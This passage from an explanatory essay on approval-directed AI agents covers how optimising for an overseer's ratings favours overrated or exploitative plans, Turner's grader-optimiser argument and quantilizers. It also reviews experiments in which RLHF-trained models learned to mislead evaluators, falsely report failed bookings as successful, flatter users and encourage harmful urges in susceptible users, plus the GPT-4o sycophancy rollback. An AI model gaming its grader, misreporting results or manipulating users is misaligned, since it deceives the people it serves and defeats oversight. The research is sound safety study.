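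The density of large errors falls off as $1/x^3$. A plan of value $v$ needs an error of $r - v$ to reach a rating of $r$, and for large $r$ that density is proportional to roughly $1 + 3v/r$. Averaging over the possible values of $v$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V \mid R = r\,] \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Among the highest ratings, a higher rating is a sign of a worse plan. With 1,000 plans, the top-rated plan typically has a rating of around 27 and an expected value of about 0.12. With a million plans, its rating is typically around 850 and its expected value about 0.004, hardly better than a plan chosen at random.

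A rating of 850 can plausibly come only from an overseer's error, because no plan is worth even 10, but an occasional error is as large as 850. The plan with the biggest error therefore wins, whatever its value. A moderately high rating can still come from real quality, so a search that stopped sooner would do better.

Nobody knows in general which kind of tail an overseer's errors have. Past ratings are weak evidence, because a few hundred ordinary plans may contain no large errors. Much of the dispute over approval-directed agents comes from different guesses about the tail.

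### Hugh's errors and the predictor's errors

Arthur can't look up how Hugh would rate a plan that Hugh has never seen. It relies on a model that predicts his ratings, and the model makes mistakes of its own. The number Arthur maximises is really

$$\hat{R} = V + E_H + E_M$$

where $E_H$ is Hugh's error about the plan and $E_M$ is the model's error about Hugh. The search favours both, in proportion to their variances. If the error variance of 9 in the normal model were made up of 4 from Hugh and 5 from the predictor, the winner of 1,000 plans would owe about 4.1 points to Hugh's mistakes and 5.1 to the predictor's.

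Suppose Arthur shows the winning plan to the real Hugh, who rates it about 5.1, half of what the model predicted. The gap shows that something is wrong with the model, but Hugh's rating still includes 4.1 points of his own error, which he can't see. Christiano recommends a similar check in *Approval directed agents*. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, because that also covers the cases where Arthur only believes it knows.

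Such checks can cover only a small share of what an agent considers. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, estimates that a useful system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, since even one person considers several plans a second. The plans would also be in the AI's own terms, which people can't read. A learned substitute for the overseer therefore has to evaluate them, and Byrnes lists as an open problem what happens when its evaluations differ from the person's.

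Christiano was less worried about this. He argued on Arbital, a website where alignment researchers discussed one another's ideas, that anyone with the vaguest understanding of people could guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a massive crater of behaviour that is good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating him. In his view, a system that lands anywhere in the crater will eventually reach the right behaviour.

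In a comment, Christiano reports an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to the way such a predictor might generalise. From its examples, the predictor might learn a rule such as "the human approves actions that maximise expected utility", with its own definition of utility. The rule would match the user's judgements of everyday actions but might not match their judgement of a drastic one. It might rank killing the users above every other action, and the predictor would then predict that they would approve.

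Christiano replied that, to a person, this is a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve. He thought the important question was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that this might look so obvious to us partly because we are humans predicting humans. Another comment on Arbital, arguing for the same approach, gives the example of a user asking an AI to paint all the cars pink. It says the AI should treat the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. The user would reject plans with huge side effects, so the AI should learn to avoid them, as it would learn anything else.

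The opposing view is that ordinary learning doesn't meet the required standard. One commenter on Arbital insists that a "good enough" prediction must be "really actually accurate", not just reasonable given the data so far. The commenter adds that covering every case might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level.

Christiano's example is convincing for murder, since a predictor that got murder wrong would be useless for anything. But Arthur can still choose a bad action if the predictor is wrong about something else. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one action in a million. If Hugh tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions, he would have a 99% chance of finding no error. If Arthur searches a million candidates, it has a 63% chance of meeting at least one overrated action, and will choose it. Ryan Carey made the same point in reply to Christiano. The crater picture seems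 right to him for actions distributed like human actions, but an agent that optimises can still end up at an unforeseen maximum with catastrophic results.

Arthur could also stop and ask when it is unsure, since Hugh would approve of the action "consult Hugh". This protects against errors to which the predictor assigns some probability. Yudkowsky's rule would be dangerous because it gives confident answers.

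### Turner's argument against aiming at ratings

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, drew a more drastic conclusion in 2022, first in an essay with Garrett Baker and then in a sequel. He thinks that people should give up on agents motivated by ratings altogether. He calls them grader-optimisers. A grader is whatever produces the rating, and a grader-optimiser is an agent whose main or only aim is to make that rating come out high. His argument has four steps:

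1. An agent that cares only about its rating gains as much from fooling the grader as from doing the job.
2. If plans can be long and varied enough, some of them will fool any grader that people know how to build.
3. A capable agent that searches those plans for the highest rating will find the ones that fool the grader.
4. It will therefore carry out a plan that exploits the grader, whatever its designers wanted the rating to measure.

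Turner is about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans, and the grader must not be fooled by any of them.

He thinks a simpler task doesn't help. A grader that checks whether an AI has picked five flowers is as open to exploitation as one that judges human happiness, because the agent searches for anything that gets a high score. He takes this as a sign that the design is at fault and that the complexity of human values isn't the main difficulty.

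All of this can happen without the agent tampering with anything. Suppose a plan's grade is how highly Albert Einstein would rate it if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent can't tamper with him, but some descriptions of plans might still lead the imagined Einstein to a foolish answer. The short planning horizon that stops Arthur from doctoring its log therefore doesn't prevent this problem, because Arthur only needs to choose among possible actions by their predicted ratings, as the rule requires.

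Turner illustrates his preference with a mother whose child has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she makes the child, whom Turner calls evaluation-child, care about whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes the child, whom he calls value-child, care about working hard and behaving well. At first, both children do their homework and both mothers relax.

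As evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher scores to plans that keep him near the gym, and he works a little less and visits the gym more. Later he studies the model systematically. Perhaps it normally returns an 8 or a 9, but returns ten million if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left. He writes the scribbles because he wants only the highest evaluation.

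Value-child has no reason to look for such mistakes. Turner imagines value-child's first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that he'll daydream about it in maths. He wants to learn, so he makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away. He also judges plans, and can misjudge them. A correspondent suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction. Turner accepts that value-child could make such a mistake, but says value-child isn't looking for one.

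An approval-directed agent chooses single actions, and Turner grants that there are far fewer of these than whole plans. If the agent has only a small set of actions to choose from, he expects the problem to be "pretty tame". But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he thinks a smart agent will find seriously adversarial ones. Three paragraphs might contain 300 words, and even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{900}$ sequences of that length. Nearly all are gibberish, but the number of readable ones is still enormous.

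This conflicts with Christiano's account of how the design fails. In *Approval directed agents*, he claims that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and that trial and error can fix this. On Turner's view, Arthur uses the extra intelligence to find plans that Hugh overrates.

Whether Christiano or Turner is right depends partly on the tail of Hugh's error distribution. If his errors are normally distributed and unrelated to harm, a more intelligent agent finds slightly better plans with inflated ratings, and Christiano is roughly right. If a few errors are enormous, Turner is roughly right. Hugh seems more likely to make enormous errors when rating long free-form text than when rating a choice between two boxes. But Turner's third step also depends on how the agent searches, since an agent that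 considers only three plans will rarely come across a one-in-a-million mistake.

### Whether an agent with its own values does better

Rohin Shah called Turner's argument important and agreed that anyone who builds a system that searches for high ratings has to take it into account. He disagreed that the answer is to build something else, because every alternative he knows of has a similar weakness. People supply information about what is good, which influences the plans the AI selects, and strong selection can turn a small error in this process into a large one.

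For instance, the mother may fail to produce value-child and instead get what Shah calls "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Similarly, if people train an AI to value diamonds but once reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds, the AI may come to value pictures. Its makers are then no better off than if it were trying to trick them, even though it isn't.

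Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Weakening one of the many influences that make someone love their mother doesn't turn them against her, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a grader-optimiser. Shah replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. He imagines a grader that sees all the reasoning behind a plan and rejects any plan to make the agent much smarter without making the grader smarter too.

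He also argued that an agent with its own values still faces pressure to find errors. Suppose an AI values diamonds and runs a fleet of diamond factories. It discovers a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in the stones. Its search for efficiency has produced a borderline case, and it must now decide whether the stones still count as diamonds. Turner answered that such an agent comes across errors by accident and wants to avoid them, while a grader-optimiser seeks them out.

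The two then tried to settle what a grader-optimiser is. Turner had published a sketch of a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program proposes changes to a plan, predicts their consequences, and keeps those that lead to more diamonds. Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimiser, since the program's only purpose seemed to be to raise the output of its diamond evaluator. Turner said the difference lay partly in where the proposals come from. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will tend to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high evaluations will also think of plans such as studying how the evaluator works. He admitted that he didn't have a satisfactory definition.

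Shah accepted the point about proposals but thought it helped his side. If an agent's safety depends on what training rewarded, a comparison of the two designs has to explain how each is trained, and Turner's argument mostly leaves this out. Someone also has to judge whether the agent in training has really made a diamond, so the overseer can be fooled at that stage too.

Wei Dai disputed the idea that people are a reassuring example. Humans have their own values and don't set out to fool themselves, he pointed out, yet they regularly invent or join cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many thoughts as a society does, and could come across as many dangerous ones. He also worried that an AI that holds back from searching would lose to a competitor that doesn't. Turner thinks the one that searches everything would lose, because it has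 to spend effort defending its evaluator against what it finds.

Shah's objection succeeds against the claim that agents with their own values are clearly safer, but it is a much weaker defence of approval-directed agents. He and Turner agree that choosing plans by a flawed prediction of what is good favours plans that the prediction overrates, and Arthur's rule chooses plans this way. They disagree about whether any other way of choosing would be better.

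### Approval for each step of thought

One way to narrow the search is to have Hugh's approval govern Arthur's internal steps too, which Christiano hopes is possible. *Approval directed agents* describes an Arthur that performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, not because it will help predict Hugh's ratings.

Suppose Arthur could either scan a million descriptions of a bridge repair for the one Hugh would rate highest, or think of ten sensible repairs and compare them. If Hugh would disapprove of the scan, Arthur never runs it. As a rough estimate from the normal model, choosing from ten plans instead of a million cuts the error in the winning plan's rating from 13.8 points to 4.4, while the plan's true value falls only from 1.5 to 0.5. If the errors are long-tailed, the narrow search would usually find a plan that is both better and less overrated.

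The rule can't govern every step a program takes. A program moves a number from one memory register to another because that is its next instruction, and predicting Hugh's opinion of the move would require moving more numbers. Christiano accepts this and thinks it is harmless. Simple routines can handle the lowest level, as long as someone chose them because they lead to steps that Hugh approves.

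One reader of the essay objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from plans to the reasoning behind them. If Hugh can misjudge a bridge repair, he can also misjudge a step in the reasoning that leads to it. That is true, but his errors about steps may be smaller, because a step such as "list three materials that don't rust" leaves less room for a trick than a finished plan does. However, there are vastly more steps than plans, and a harmless-looking series of steps could still lead to a bad result.

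A more practical difficulty is that engineers don't write a modern AI system's reasoning step by step. They train a large network and keep whatever performs well. Christiano originally thought this kind of blind search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, because the designers would have no control over what went on inside. He compared the result to humans, who don't reliably try to have as many descendants as possible, even though evolution selected them for having descendants. He later came to think such training could probably work, but said he still had to find out either how to handle it or exactly what the obstacle was.

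Byrnes offers a different reason for hope, based on human psychology. He builds on a 2018 discussion by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who pointed out that the plan "brainwash the human" gets a low score if the agent presents it to the person before brainwashing him.

Byrnes thinks that pride works in the same way. Someone who admires an honest mentor wants his praise, but usually won't lie to get it, even when sure the lie would succeed, because he imagines the mentor being appalled by it. So people can care about approval without manipulating the person who gives it, at least some of the time. Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether this leads to a safe design. A reader asked what would correct the imagined mentor if his approval drifted away from what is really good. Such drift would be the same kind of error as the predictor's, and Turner's evaluation-child also consulted an imagined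 parent.

### Sampling from the top instead of taking the top

Another remedy is to make Arthur search less hard without changing the ratings. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents called quantilizers. Her abstract gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a way of generating actions that its makers already trust. It might be the range of things a competent person would do in the same position. The agent ranks these actions by predicted rating and discards all but the top fraction $q$. It then picks one of the remainder at random, with the same relative chances as before. If $\gamma(a)$ is the chance of action $a$ under the base distribution, the quantilizer's chance of taking it is

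$$p_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_q}[\,c\,] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\,c\,]$$

Suppose one in a million of the trades that careful traders make would set off a crash. If an agent picks at random from the top-rated 1% of such trades, the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000, even if the rating puts every disastrous trade at the top. The same reasoning applies to harms that nobody thought to measure. An agent that always took the highest-rated trade could cause a crash every time.

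In the long-tailed model, a plan drawn at random from the top 1% has an expected value of about 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the best of 1,000 plans and 0.004 for the best of a million. The random draw does better because most plans in the top 1% got there through modest errors, and some through real quality. With normally distributed errors, a random draw from the top 1% has an expected value of about 0.84, compared with 1.0 for the best of 1,000, so the protection sacrifices little.

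Quantilizing relies on trusting the base distribution instead of the ratings. If one trade in 1,000 in the base is disastrous and the agent picks from the top 0.1%, the bound allows a disaster every time. Turner objected that nobody has said what the base should be for an ambitious task. If every possible plan is equally likely, there may be no $q$ for which most of the top plans are good. Human behaviour is a more trustworthy base, but then the agent rarely does anything that people wouldn't. To find a plan as good as a person's best idea in a million, it needs a $q$ of about one in a million, which multiplies the harm the bound allows by a million.

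One critic concluded that quantilizing adds little, because picking from the top fraction $q$ is about as powerful as a perfect search restricted to strategies that fit in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits (about 10 bits for the top thousandth and 20 for the top millionth). Optimisation this mild may be a fatal defect for someone who wants an AI to make discoveries, but it is less of a problem for someone who wants a slightly better trader.

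The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that takes ten actions, each from the top tenth, can make a particular combination of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If each action does separate harm, the total expected harm rises at most tenfold, provided the base distribution remains trustworthy in the situations the agent's earlier actions create. If the harm comes from the combination, the guarantee is nearly useless. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole ten-step plans, but then someone has to supply a trusted distribution over plans, and the ratings have to apply to each plan as a whole.

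Demski has proposed a recursive version that also samples among ways of judging. The system starts with a trusted distribution over judges, has them evaluate one another, samples from the top fraction $q$, and repeats. In principle, this can improve the standard of judgement, whereas an ordinary quantilizer keeps using the ratings it was given. But each round can multiply the chance of picking a bad judge by $1/q$. After three rounds at 10%, a judge with a one-in-a-million chance of being picked at the start could have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The starting judges may also share a blind spot about what makes a good judge, in which case every round favours judges with the same blind spot.

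## What experiments show when language models are trained on human approval

Chatbots trained on human ratings are the AI systems in everyday use that most resemble Arthur. In experiments on them, researchers can compare what people approved with what was true, and so measure errors that had to be assumed in the last section's models.

### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three stages. First, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores reproduce those choices. In the most widely used version, the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

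$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the score, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, training adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the way it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

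Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's chance of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Unlike Arthur, a model trained by RLHF needn't be predicting anybody's opinion when it answers, because it has habits that earned high scores in training. The penalty also keeps it close to its old behaviour, and nothing in Arthur's rule does that. Its raters may have spent a minute on each answer, while Christiano's Hugh gets a few hours. So we can learn more from RLHF about what people approve than about how Arthur would behave. But both systems favour whatever a learned model of human judgement overrates.

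A variant called best-of-$N$ is closer to Arthur. The language model writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Arthur also picks the option with the highest rating, but he has more options to choose from.

Shapira and colleagues use both methods to study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that best-of-$N$ changes the rate of sycophantic answers by

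$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $g$ is 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. As $N$ grows, only answers near the top of the range count. Sycophancy therefore rises if flattering answers are overrepresented there, even when they score badly on average.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 3. Agreement therefore averages 0.3, well below correction, and picking the highest-scoring of five answers cuts the rate of agreement to about 10%. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 raises it to about 87%, because 100 answers usually include a charming one that agrees. A developer who tested only the best of five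 would conclude that selection reduces agreement.

The effect also depends on the original model's answers being mixed. If it almost never endorses the false belief, training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the original model already had.

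### Approval rises and correctness doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known right answers.

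Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the arguments, with three minutes for each. Ten student programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
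|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings by people with no time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: comparisons by users of a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

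The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't stopped trying. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71%, 76% and 90% in the three cases), so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

When the original reading model was wrong, its errors were often easy to detect. For example, it might defend answer A at the start of an argument and answer B at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because made-up statistics supported it.

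In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the original's program as faulty. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on testing the code instead of reading it.

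Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The approval reward therefore probably caused the problem, since the same kind of training worked well with a better reward.

The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward was an automatic stand-in for human ratings. The stand-in was reasonable, though, because it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

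### Buyers, voters and readers

A year later, El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) found a similar pattern with newer models and a different kind of approval. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages, and training pushed each model towards the winning messages.

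A second training method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments, making it more like Arthur. On average, the model won slightly more often with this method than with the first. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. These are its results for the second method, as percentages of messages.

| Content found | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
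|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misdescribed product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, but the news article reported at least 78.

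The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than this. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The summary pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain comes from the other training method, which raised misdescription by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

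Llama's social media posts are an exception, because they became both more popular and more accurate. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. Whether it does depends on what the audience likes and what faults the model started with.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that the simulated buyers had roughly human tastes in sales pitches. The comparison didn't test whether people would have noticed a false claim, and nobody ran the same check for the elections or the news.

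### A few susceptible users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give companies free ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

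In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users' urges to use drugs or commit violence, because users who told it about these urges gave a thumbs-up when it did.

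These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short planning horizon was no protection. A bad answer earned its reward at once.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model still learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful urges while treating everyone else well. It identified these users from clues in their background, and the result held even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

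An approval-directed agent that predicts each user's own rating would make the same distinction, because the two groups approve of different answers. If the agent gave harmful answers to all of the susceptible 2% and to nobody else, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by only two percentage points, which would be easy to miss. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't distinguish this model from the original.

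The researchers' remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at spotting.

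When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence about what drives the model's behavior. But it could reassure an overseer who relied on reading it.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose which ones would reward bad answers. They call the feedback in one setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how many such people there are. The next year, a company trained a model partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had to withdraw it.

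### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

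The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings can change which answer gets the higher total score. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on the thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. If they make up 35%, it loses by $0.70 - 0.65 = 0.05$. Strong training would then turn a mostly honest model into a mostly flattering one.

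Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

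The user trial was a poor check on a model trained partly to please users. Users supplied both the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the new reward and the judgments in the trial, so any preference for flattery that affected the ratings would also have raised the trial's results. The trial also added another round of selection by approval, this time among whole models.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

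OpenAI published this account of its own mistake within a week of the withdrawal and gave no figures. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. Other kinds of training can also make a model sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares how ordinary models and versions trained to have a warmer manner answer the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt. Questions that a model gets wrong either way cancel out, which isolates the errors caused by the user's belief.

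### Why people rate flattery highly

The GPT-4o episode suggests that users reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how often 11 models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases, on average.

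The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. GPT-4o and the other models tested are now old, so these rates don't describe today's leading systems.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes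 were larger.

People still preferred the sycophantic version. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported nearly the same results in a preprint based on two of the experiments. In the third experiment, added in the later version, the researchers told some readers that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers rated the advice lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

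None of these chatbots was trained on the participants' ratings, but people gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that training on such ratings would make a chatbot agree with users more, because even gentle training increases agreement when agreement gets a higher average score. The theory may not apply directly to these experiments, because each participant rated one chatbot and never compared the two.

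The imagined disputes are better evidence than the real ones that the sycophantic advice was worse, because they came from posts where a crowd had already judged the writer to be wrong. There was no such verdict on the participants' own conflicts, and those who were in the right had less reason to apologise. The study also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so it can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. It mostly recorded what people said they would do, but it also examined their messages to the other person. In these, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

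### Whether slower ratings would fix this

A defender of approval-direction can say that all of this evidence concerns hasty ratings, not the considered ones that Arthur is meant to predict. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement on GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Wen and colleagues' reading task fits this objection well. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. They had to rely on the model's argument and a quick search of the text, so a model that had learned to argue persuasively had a large advantage.

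The best evidence for the objection is the experiment that rewarded the model for correctness. For the reading questions, "correct" meant the answer chosen by a group of three to five people with no time limit, so the training in effect rewarded agreement with considered human judgement. The model became more accurate and less misleading.

But another of their reward models also learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the language model's wrong answers before it was trained on this reward model, and 65.1% afterward. This reward model predicted how individuals would judge an answer and its supporting argument, whereas the correctness reward used a group's settled answer to each question. The individuals may have fallen for clever arguments despite having time, or the reward model may have predicted their judgments badly. The results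 are consistent with either explanation. They also don't show whether people with more time would have accepted the trained model's wrong answers, because the evaluators had only three minutes.

More time doesn't help people who lack a fact, like those watching the diamond through cameras. Someone booking a flight can study a false confirmation for hours without seeing the error that the tool returned. They would catch the problem if they rated the response later, after learning that the booking doesn't exist.

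People judging their own behaviour can be biased even when they know the facts. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had an eight-turn conversation about a conflict they knew first-hand, and still rated flattering responses higher. Another hour might make them more self-critical, or it might help them think of better excuses. Asking someone with no stake in the dispute seems more promising, and the Reddit forum is a rough version of that. For Arthur, the choice of Hugh can therefore matter as much as how long Hugh thinks.

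*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the underlying problem is asking people which of two answers they prefer. Preferences have many interacting parts, and a choice between two answers can't express them all. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that tends to accompany quality, so these choices still reflect it. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy.

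Enough paired comparisons would teach a reward model to prefer honesty to flattery if raters chose the honest answer whenever they saw the two side by side. Comparisons lose a lot of information, but they can preserve this preference. More data won't help if the raters prefer flattery, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many people do when the subject is their own conduct. Fixing that requires changing the raters or what they know, but not the comparison format.

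Wen and colleagues also note that judgements from experts with no time limit cost too much for large-scale training. At the same hourly wage, the money that buys 180,000 one-minute ratings buys only 1,000 three-hour ratings. A system trained on the three-hour ratings would have better but far fewer examples, so it would have to guess Hugh's considered view in many more unfamiliar cases.

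## Outputs that change the judgement of the person rating them

Reading a proposal can change Hugh's beliefs or wishes, and his rating then partly reflects that change. The chatbots in the last section mostly exploited preferences that people already had, but an output can also create the preference that earns it a high rating.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An AI agent is "wireheading" when it gets its reward by tampering with the source of the reward, like a person with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one.

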